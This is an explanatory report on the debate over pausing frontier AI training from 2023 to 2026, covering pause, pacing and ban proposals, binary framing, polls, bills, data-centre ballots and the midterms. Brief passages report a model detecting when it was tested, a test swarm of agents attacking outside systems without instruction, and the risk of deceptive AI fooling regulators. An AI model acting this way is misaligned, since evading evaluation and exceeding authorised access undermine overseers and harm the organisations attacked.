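# Public participation and yes-or-no framing in the debate over pausing frontier AI training

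## What a pause could mean, and the ways the public can be asked about it

The AI pause debate is about whether companies should stop training AI systems more capable than those already in use, either temporarily or indefinitely. It reached a wide public in March 2023, when *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published by the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, called on laboratories to halt this training for at least six months. Supporters of a pause fear that such systems could escape human control, or help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Opponents expect a pause to fail, delay useful discoveries, or give China the lead.

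By the end of 2026 the debate had reached the US Congress. American developers were working under a voluntary accord that six company heads had signed with President Trump in September. It relies largely on auditors. The Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), saw an opening for binding rules once Democrats take control of Congress in 2027, though the president dislikes such rules. All sides now cite public opinion, but the significance of a public "yes" depends on what respondents took "pause" to mean.

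### What stops and what keeps running

A company trains a model by using thousands of specialised chips to process very large amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Engineers measure the amount of computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Once training ends, the company runs the finished model to answer users' requests, which is called inference. Frontier training means training models more capable than any now in use, and pausing it would not stop companies from running the models they already have.

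Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the organisation 80,000 Hours, observes that the words "slow down AI" make a lot of listeners picture someone unplugging ChatGPT, when they could go on using it exactly as before. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a paper on enforcement, likewise assumes that developers under a halt give up frontier research but may still serve existing models. In a small real example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, as the Japanese outlet Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Small-scale internal research continued.

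The line between running a model and training one is less clear in some drafts. A House bill introduced in September 2026 would bar companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning (further training to adapt a finished model) the systems it covers, and from deploying unreleased ones, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Read literally, the bill would let a company keep offering a large model it had already released, but might not let it retrain that model to correct a fault.

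### The options between stopping and carrying on

A pause, or moratorium, halts frontier training for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold. The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) sets no time limit. It would bar the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. If nobody ever learns how, the pause would be permanent.

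A conditional pause begins only when a stated trigger occurs, such as a dangerous test result. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early paper on the idea, ties the halt to tests for dangerous capabilities and notes that earlier calls for a moratorium lacked any such link. The Existential Risk Observatory, in *New AI safety treaty paper out*, proposes a treaty that would start a pause when government AI safety institutes judge the risks unacceptable. A domestic version, the Frontier Act, is before Congress and would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A person can support a conditional pause and still want training to continue this year without contradiction.

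A slowdown, also called pacing, means continuing frontier development at a deliberately reduced rate. Rodriguez describes one method, a cap on the computing power that any company may use to train a single model, which governments would raise only gradually. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes another, in which a company would wait 60 to 90 days after a large jump in capability before using the new model to improve its successor, and a regulator could extend the wait. Mynavi News reports that Amodei considers a stop or a pause both hard to achieve and undesirable, so he would answer no if asked about a pause and yes if asked about a slowdown.

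Some people have asked for even less than that. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools for pacing AI development. The copy that the blogger Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* has 1,224 signatories. Zvi reads the letter as a request for the ability to slow down later, without any change of speed now. By contrast, a September text from the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the laboratories to immediately negotiate among themselves a pacing framework that third parties could verify.

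A superintelligence ban prohibits building AI that far exceeds human ability and leaves other AI development legal. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for such a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. What a ban covers depends on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary of a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The text they later unveiled covered systems that exceed human cognitive ability or are able to destroy or disempower humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The summary's wording would cover an AI that only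 equalled people, but the later wording might not. The bill would also impose a pause until a new federal department had safety rules in place.

A ban on superintelligence can also restrict more training than a pause. Nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligent system, so a cautious drafter sets the limit low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times higher. The proposed treaty would therefore stop some training that the bill's pause would permit, including runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025.

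Unrestricted continuation means no public limit on the pace of frontier development. US federal policy in late 2026 came close to this because, according to The Standard, a Trump executive order rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. Some people who take the dangers seriously defend unrestricted continuation. In a 2023 debate summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would drive work into illegal laboratories and less cautious countries, and would slow safety research by making it wait for government approval.

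### Six things every proposal has to settle

None of these labels is specific enough yet for a legislature to enact. Somebody still has to decide what must halt and above what threshold, who the halt applies to, what triggers it, how inspectors check compliance, and what ends it.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects models to keep improving under a cap on training compute, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same amount of computation. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research as well. The same improvements make any fixed compute threshold less effective over time. The draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) provides for lowering its limits over time, and the House bill would have the head of the new department adjust the threshold every year. A threshold based on capability, such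 as the ability to take down a power grid unaided, is closer to the actual danger, but it requires a test that people trust, while a compute threshold only requires counting FLOP.

The trigger for a pause can be a date, a treaty's entry into force, a test result or an official's finding. Pauses can also differ in who must comply. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might have about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

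The treaty drafts include intrusive verification rules. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more computing power outside monitored facilities than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, about $500,000 worth in 2025. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. In the model, as computing power grows, a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation can last through month 18.9. That figure depends on the example's assumptions and isn't a forecast, but it suggests that a pause's length and its verification are hard to negotiate separately.

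How a pause would end has had the least attention. Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none that specifies what must be achieved for the whole treaty to lapse. A fixed end date is easy to verify but does not measure risk. A council of experts could judge the risk, but governments could dispute its judgement. As a compromise, Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation that the parties founded at the start would set the conditions for resuming training.

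Two invented proposals, a treaty and an emergency brake, combine parts of real ones. The treaty comes mostly from Scher and colleagues, and the emergency brake mostly from the Frontier Act.

| | The treaty | The emergency brake |
|---|---|---|
| What halts | All training above the limit, and research into more powerful methods | Further training at the one company concerned |
| Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute | A model that can disable a power grid unaided |
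| Trigger | The treaty enters into force | A federal official finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who must comply | Every developer in the United States, China and other member states | Large American developers |
| How inspectors check | Chip registers, data-centre inspections, whistleblowers | Licensed auditors inside the company |
| What ends it | Broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built safely | Six months pass, or the company fixes the fault sooner |

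The treaty and the brake both count as a "yes to a pause", but a supporter of the treaty has good reasons to vote against the brake. The brake stops nothing now, and by the time it operates, the dangerous model already exists and could be stolen. It also relies on tests, and Rodriguez recounts that safety testers found that Astra, OpenAI's 2026 flagship model, could detect about half the time that it was being tested. Foreign developers would also carry on.

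A supporter of the brake can object to the treaty just as reasonably. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo beneficial capabilities, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry, potentially for decades. Someone who thinks present models are manageable, and wants a halt only once there is evidence of danger, would have to accept these losses before that evidence existed. Supporters of the brake and supporters of the treaty would both answer yes to "Do you support a pause on advanced AI?", but they would disagree in a vote on either text.

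Everyone in the 2023 debate thought AI was dangerous, but they could not agree on what a pause was. David Manheim, one of the participants, wrote afterwards that many opponents had opposed something different from what supporters meant to suggest.

### Three meanings of binary framing

Binary framing is presenting a question that has many possible answers as a choice between two. People who complain about it can mean quite different things.

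Yes-or-no framing may refer to the wording of a question, as when a pollster asks "pause or continue?" and accepts no other answer. Survey researchers call this a forced-choice question. If it needs a remedy, the remedy is to add a middle option such as "slow down".

Yes-or-no framing may mean a debate divided into two camps. WLRN reported that when company heads called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump dismissed them and called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Treating that exchange as two-sided puts Amodei with Sanders, although Amodei opposes a pause and Sanders has written one into a bill. Headlines can also blur such differences. After Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause, regulation and a superintelligence ban in one post, Landes objected in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that these were separate policies and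 that combining them in a single headline served nobody.

Or they may mean the final decision, which often is yes or no. A bill passes or fails, and a member of Congress who likes the Sanders–Casar department but not its ban gets one vote on the whole package. That isn't misleading, but it matters how much choice came earlier. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits and data-centre costs, which senators would then amend before voting on passage. Both are yes-or-no votes, but senators could change almost anything in the bill between them.

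### Six ways of asking the public

In an opinion poll, a polling firm questions a sample that it selects or weights to resemble the population. The firm or its client writes the questions and usually the answer options. The results are percentages, which are not binding and may reflect people's first reactions to an unfamiliar subject.

Anyone who sees a petition may sign it. The organisers write the text, and readers can only sign it or leave it, so the result is a count of supporters but not of opponents. One copy of the Statement on Superintelligence's page showed a total of 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition on another campaign group's site.

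In a referendum, all eligible voters accept or reject a text, and the result is sometimes legally binding. Depending on the place, the text is drafted by a legislature or by a group of citizens who gather enough signatures. The United States holds no national referendums, but local ones are common. In November 2026, voters passed more than 40 measures restricting data centres by Crowell & Moring's count, or about 33 by the tally Landes cites. Landes attributes those votes mainly to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so they are poor evidence of what voters think about frontier training.

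In an open consultation, a government or company publishes questions and invites anyone to reply. Because participants select themselves, organised interests and people with strong feelings tend to be overrepresented. Officials receive many arguments, and usually a summary of them, but nobody can reliably infer from these what the population thinks.

The two remaining forms use a mini-public, a group of people whom organisers choose by lot to resemble the population and who learn about a question before answering it. In a deliberative poll, members fill in a questionnaire, read briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts, and fill in the same questionnaire again. The organisers write the questions, usually with advisers from different sides, and researchers compare the two sets of answers to measure how far views moved.

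A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several sessions and writes recommendations. DemocracyNext, in *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, reports over 1,000 such assemblies and related forums worldwide. The commissioning body sets the question, but the members draft the answer, so they could combine the treaty's inspectors with the emergency brake's trigger even if no pollster had offered that combination. The commissioning body can normally ignore the recommendations.

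## How the demand was put in public, from 2023 to 2026

Voters have not yet had a ballot on frontier training itself. Their options have come from open letters, company essays and bills, whose writers chose what to offer. If the debate has become a choice between "pause" and "continue", the public record should show that fewer proposals have serious backers than before, that people's positions follow their party, and that proposals between a halt and unrestricted development are losing support. These changes need not occur together, since a debate can divide by party while the number of proposals grows.

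### The 2023 letter and the quarrel that followed

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter requesting a pause of at least six months on training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Over 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who now runs a competing AI company. A yes-or-no count would have grouped together the people who refused to support the pause, although their positions differed. TechCrunch reported at the end of that month that ethicists complained the letter ignored the harms AI was already doing. Nora Belrose expected a pause to make AI less safe. Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what the laboratories would do with the extra time. He thought the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their alignment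 (whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend) was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

The ethicists' complaint grew into a dispute of its own. Thorburn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* that the reaction to the letter revealed an early conflict between two identities. One group worried most about what AI is already doing to society, and the other worried most that powerful future systems will act against human interests. The paper calls the two stereotypes Ethics and Alignment. In the caricature, Ethics people care about bias, inequality and mistreated workers, see the problems as social, and think the excitement about AI is overdone. Alignment people care about human extinction, see a technical problem, and think the excitement is justified.

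Both groups had grievances that made the caricature easy to believe. People on the ethics side had warned about biased algorithms for years with little attention or funding, and some had lost their jobs for it. They then saw regulators and donors turn to extinction scenarios. People on the alignment side felt that critics mocked them instead of answering their arguments, and some critics had traced all of the alignment side's concerns to racism or eugenics.

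Thorburn and colleagues accept that alignment and ethics researchers differ greatly on one question. Alignment researchers generally think that developers will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers give this a negligible chance for the foreseeable future. Many other disagreements follow from that one, including how urgent the matter is and which regulations would be proportionate. But both groups doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, and both blame competitive pressure and weak accountability for the harm. There are also disagreements within each group. Thorburn and colleagues list seven questions that divide people, among them whether uncontrollable AI might cause extinction, whether "intelligence" can be quantified, and whether AI companies benefit from talk of catastrophe. If each is answered yes or no,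 there are 128 possible combinations. Most are probably rare because the answers are correlated, but according to the paper, many people hold views that fit neither stereotype. Politics does not separate the groups, since both the left and the right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who do not.

The paper warns that the two-camp story could come true because people believe it. Political scientists call it sorting when people's opinions fall into mutually exclusive groups. A sorted group has fewer "surprising validators", members whose agreement with the other side carries weight because it is unexpected. With fewer of them, each group understands the other less well and stereotypes it more easily.

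Thorburn and colleagues argue from examples and do not measure how many people fit either stereotype. They believe that most people in the field want to bridge the divide, but they also give no count for this, and they withheld some references to protect individuals. The divide they describe is different from the one between pausing and continuing, because a person in either group could support or oppose a six-month halt. Their argument may help explain why the letter caused so much anger. The letter made a yes-or-no demand during a rivalry over money and attention, and people could take it as a test of whose side they were on.

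### A prohibition instead of a pause

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a new statement calling for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Its 2023 letter had called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The new statement didn't mention a specific model or length of time, so someone who thought the six-month pause was pointless could still sign it.

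The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that works on the same risks, reported more than 50,000 signatories in its newsletter, under the heading "Bipartisan Coalition for Superintelligence Moratorium". Both "moratorium" and "prohibition" can be defended, because the prohibition has conditions for lifting it, but a reader who saw only the heading might have expected a temporary halt like the one in 2023. Opponents are usually the ones accused of restating the demand in this way, but the Center was sympathetic to it.

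The 2025 statement also made public support a condition for lifting the ban but did not specify how to establish it. A poll, a referendum and a citizens' assembly could give different answers. Later proposals have not replaced the idea of a ban, and the campaign group ControlAI still prefers one to pacing.

### The companies ask for a brake

In June 2026 the demand began to come from inside the industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, as Quartz (2026) reported. They loosely modeled the idea on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles. All the leading laboratories would have to take part, and each would need a credible way to prove it had slowed.

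Clark and Favaro had asked for an option in this post, but some readers thought it asked for less and others thought it asked for much more. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. He thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai described the same post as a "Public Call for a Global Pause in Frontier AI Development".

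The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on 28 July. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said this was needed because competition puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees signed on the first day. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Fortune (2026) adds Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list that day and counted 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. The total had reached 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the letter.

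OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so it wasn't a staff revolt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape the wording. The number of signatures doesn't show what share of employees agree, because those who disagreed had nothing to sign.

The television station 6abc ran a report headed *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* in AI development. Fortune reported more carefully that the letter's signatories wanted tools to use only if a slowdown became necessary. Someone who opposed a slowdown and read the 6abc headline would have opposed the letter, even though the letter's text would have let that person later vote against one.

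Supporters had trouble with the term as well. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, defines pacing as moderating the time at which developers in a given jurisdiction produce AI above a specified capability level. If a company's next model would cross that level and a regulator makes the company wait a year, the delay is pacing for the industry as a whole but a conditional pause for that company.

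In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi argues that the letter's opponents and supporters expect different futures. He writes that the opponents want AI to go "fast" but have in mind progress that is modest compared with what the signatories expect. People who expect AI systems to design their successors have a strong reason to want a brake, which people who expect rapid but manageable improvement largely lack. If Zvi is right, part of the disagreement is about forecasting, and new evidence could change minds. However, he supports the letter, and opponents may disagree with his account of their views.

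The debate over pausing overlapped with a dispute over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Days before the pacing letter, technology companies had signed a letter defending open models. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign it and, in a reply three days later, denied ever having advocated a ban on such models. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, later supported both pacing and open models, so a person's view on one does not determine their view on the other.

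### Amodei's essay and the replies to it

Amodei went further on 12 September, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems that nobody had told them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery. He hoped that slowing down would allow an extra year or two for alignment work before models became critically dangerous.

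The essay proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee so that they could check its safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states, especially China. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

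Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised the same access for evaluators. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Amodei wanted antitrust exemptions so that rivals could coordinate, while Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" but doubted that research would slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would do little to prevent an incident like July's, which happened in a test before any release.

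The critics disagreed with one another too. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who wants an immediate and indefinite international moratorium and says regulation is not enough. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that companies already have strong incentives to build safe systems. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but asks why Amodei, the head of the company that is winning it, should set the terms. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. A person could share Karpf's objection and still want a slower pace than Amodei does. Some people would hand the decision to a citizens' assembly.

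Others questioned Amodei's motives or attacked him personally. David Sacks, a technology investor, asked why Amodei was making the proposal at all, and several executives and investors suspected that the largest companies wanted rules that smaller competitors could not afford. In *Hey Dario* (2026), the conservative Washington Free Beacon's editors quoted his sentence about slowing down and called him the most annoying chief executive in the country. None of these criticisms addressed the proposal that AI progress should leave time for safety work, which could be sound even if Amodei stood to profit from it.

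President Trump treated the plan as a threat to the American lead in AI, while the Chinese side treated it as a way to protect that lead. Trump refused a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese side called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The newsletter writer Alberto relays these replies at second hand in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The essay gives more support to the Chinese reading, because Amodei wanted a slowdown that did not sacrifice the lead. He also backed restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

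Two Indian Express articles described the sides in the debate differently. One reported a deep divide between people who want governments to police AI and people who think regulation would crush competition. The other, quoted above for Krueger's view, said that the argument was no longer simply between "doomers" and "accelerationists", and listed separate disputes over the danger, voluntary promises, government limits and China. The second account fits the replies better. Altman and Amodei agree on the danger but differ on the need for law, while Krueger and Karpf both reject Amodei's plan but don't propose the same alternative.

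### From essays to bills and an accord

By autumn, lawmakers had the Sanders–Casar bill and the Frontier Act to choose from, and company heads had signed the voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) in November. He now proposed the outline of a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still opposed a pause, though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

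His position had changed considerably in five months. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had recommended that developers publish regular risk reports and have an independent evaluator review them. The November outline would limit how fast companies develop AI, while the June measures would only inform the public about what companies are doing.

The accord took up only part of the September essay. Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators, and that Anthropic has since begun working with some such evaluators. Auditors could verify a speed limit, but the accord did not set one. A politician can support the accord, and so endorse checks on the companies, and still oppose any slowdown, as Trump does.

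Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily paused some training. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for a little more than two weeks in the summer. Some people in the industry thought the July letter was the direct cause, according to Fortune, but both companies had just dealt with agents that broke into other organisations' systems, which was reason enough to pause. Although the pauses were short and partial, they weaken the claim that no company can risk stopping alone, at least for pauses of a few weeks.

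### What voters decided about data centres

The nearest thing to a public vote on a pause came on 3 November 2026, when voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. These buildings hold the chips that companies use to train and run AI models, along with much of the rest of the internet. Limits won in 40 of the 41 votes, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for some industrial projects. Limits won in 46 of the 47 measures decided over the whole year, according to a tally by Ballotpedia, an election reference site, cited in *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026).

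Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that about 77 per cent of the votes were for restriction. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, put the total at only 265,967 votes, or roughly 6,000 per measure. More than half of the measures came from citizens' initiatives, so they reached the ballot where opponents had already organised, and other towns might have voted differently.

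The measures were much more varied than the coverage suggested. Many applied only above a set size, often 25 megawatts of electricity demand, and some lasted for a limited period, such as 180 days. Others gave residents a say in large projects. Among the stricter measures, voters in one part of Kansas imposed a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, which only another public vote can lift. The Kansas example comes from The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Its headline describes all ten states as voting for a ban, but the article counts at least six localities that specifically did so. Mother Jones likewise describes every measure except Harwood's as a ban or a halt to all planned facilities. The National Law Review's article advises developers, who may welcome a reassuring account, but the limits it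 lists are specific enough to cast doubt on these simpler descriptions.

Redbud Consulting faced the same difficulty in *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) when it designed a tracker for the results. It assigned every outcome to "Restrict" or "Allow", a binary framing introduced after the vote so that results from differently worded questions could be added up. This is sensible for counting wins, particularly because a yes meant restriction on some ballots and permission on others, but it counts a 180-day delay the same as a ten-year ban.

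Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mother Jones that people kept bringing up data centres and utility bills. The outlet traces the movement against data centres to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from Musk's xAI facility. A data-centre limit targets frontier training imprecisely, because it affects video streaming as well as AI, and a company that one town refuses can apply to another. Still, campaigners on present harms have won binding halts on construction, while the 2023 letter's signatories have yet to win one on training. Further votes were due in Arkansas and North Dakota in December.

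### The midterm campaign

Democrats won control of Congress on the same day, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, partly credits anger over data centres. Exit polls offer some support. NBC's found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to harm society more than help it, and the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites polling in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure doesn't separate voters angry about electricity bills from voters afraid of losing control of AI. But the president's party typically loses midterm elections, and the cost of living and the war in Iran had also angered voters, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out.

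Two rival networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections independently of the candidates, fought over AI policy. Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, wants stricter rules. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. The totals in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* allow each to claim success:

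| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spent | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41, with two races not yet called |

Leading the Future has the better record, but it put money behind many candidates in safe seats, and the industry's side did badly in close contests. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI committees had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans whom AI committees backed lost. Advocates of stricter rules also lost a New York primary, in which they spent $15 million on Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. He was defeated after Leading the Future spent $8 million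 against him.

Neither side in this contest was asking for a pause. Both networks promote AI and take most of their money from the technology industry. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, citing TechCrunch, reports that a key dispute between such committees was whether one set of federal rules should override state AI laws. No large AI committee argued for stopping frontier training, and a vote for a Public First candidate was not evidence that the voter wanted it to stop.

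### Two camps, or more

The number of live options has grown since 2023. The positions below all had a named backer by November 2026.

| Position | Backer | What would happen to frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite international moratorium | Krueger | It stops now |
| Superintelligence ban, with a pause until rules exist | Sanders and Casar | It stops above a compute threshold until a new department has rules |
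| Emergency suspension | Sponsors of the Frontier Act | It continues unless an official finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Pacing by law | Amodei | It continues more slowly, under legal limits |
| Pacing that starts without a law | Altman | It continues while companies develop shared standards |
| Holding back releases | Musk | It continues, and companies keep some capabilities from the public |
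| Each company decides alone | Zuckerberg | It continues, with delays where a company finds a problem |
| No slowdown | Trump | It continues at the companies' own speed |

The exact number of rows means little, since another observer could merge or split some of them. But even a rough grouping leaves more than two positions, and people have moved between them. In 2023 Amodei thought slowing down made little sense, and he now wants a law for it. Musk signed a letter calling for a pause and now doubts that research will slow.

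The evidence of hardening is strongest along party lines. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) describe in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* how Democrats campaigned against the technology industry and won. Casar called the result an "early tremor" of a larger political upheaval over AI. Slade and colleagues, who write for the campaigning outlet More Perfect Union, count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had run on a federal moratorium on data centres, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. They don't say how many candidates with the same promise lost, so the count cannot show that the promise won votes, but it does show that a large group of members, many of them Democrats, has made it. The election may also have sorted Congress further by party. Public First did better with the Democrats it backed than with the Republicans, several of whom lost, so the new supporters of stricter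 rules will sit mainly on the Democratic side.

The partisan divide is much less clear among voters and in parts of the Republican Party. Most Republicans oppose new data centres in their own communities, Mother Jones reports, and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had suspended new data-centre connections to the grid during an audit before he lost his seat. Days before the election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the AI committees were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Leading the Future also supported a Democrat, Jared Moskowitz of Florida, who kept his seat. This evidence concerns data centres and the industry's influence. On frontier training, the clearest partisan contrast is between Trump and a few bill sponsors, which is a small sample of two large parties.

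The best-known request in 2023 was for a halt, but intermediate proposals have since gained support. Within six months in 2026, they went from a company blog post to a letter with over a thousand signatures, a commitment by two leading laboratories to admit evaluators, and an outline for legislation. Most of this progress has been on checking what companies do rather than slowing them down. Trump has refused a slowdown, Zuckerberg sees no need for the industry to act together on one, and Krueger regards anything short of stopping as too little. No government has yet limited the pace of training, and the laboratories that say they want a limit can still change their minds.

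## Whether campaigners should make one simple demand

Pacing laws and embedded evaluators are hard to explain on a placard, so campaigners who want stronger limits usually ask for something shorter, such as a pause or a ban. People understand a short demand at once, and it shows that the speaker takes the danger seriously. It may also make milder proposals look moderate, and it has fewer details that companies could use to weaken it.

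Some people who oppose making one simple demand fear advanced AI as much as the campaigners do. They expect politicians to reject the demand and then dismiss everything else its supporters want. They also worry that public pressure rewards companies for looking safe, and that a slogan can unite people who want different things.

### The 2023 forum debate

The best evidence for that last worry comes from a debate about pausing AI that Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted in September 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good. The contributors included forecasters and campaigners. Astral Codex Ten sorted their views into five positions.

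| Position | Who defended it | A main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for about six months now | Nobody | Companies need months to prepare their next big model anyway |
| Pause briefly, just before AI becomes dangerous | An anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory | Nobody may recognise the moment |
| Pause until a regulator is ready | David Manheim and Thomas Larsen | A deceptive AI could fool the regulator |
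| Stop completely | Rob Bensinger | Better chips and methods may one day let people train such systems on a laptop |
| Do not pause | Nora Belrose | Models that behave well now may be hiding other goals |

Many participants in the debate had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, yet the organisers found nobody to defend the six-month pause it requested. According to Astral Codex Ten, the letter was a compromise between different positions, and people had signed it to support one of those positions. They signed partly because the letter's simple wording left out their disagreement.

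The contributors disagreed most about when to pause. If the West were two years ahead of China, a supporter of the brief pause would save almost all of that lead for the moment before AI became dangerous. Pausing now would use up some of the lead early. It could also create what they called a compute overhang, in which chips keep improving while training is stopped, so companies can make one large jump when training resumes.

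Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, objected that Astral Codex Ten had adopted opponents' distinction between a mere pause and a regulatory one. She said campaigners mostly wanted a long pause, during which alignment research could succeed or governments could write effective rules. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore*, she describes the aim as a treaty that pauses frontier development until there is "representative oversight" and developers can proceed safely. The group's name leaves out the treaty and its conditions, so some of the confusion was predictable.

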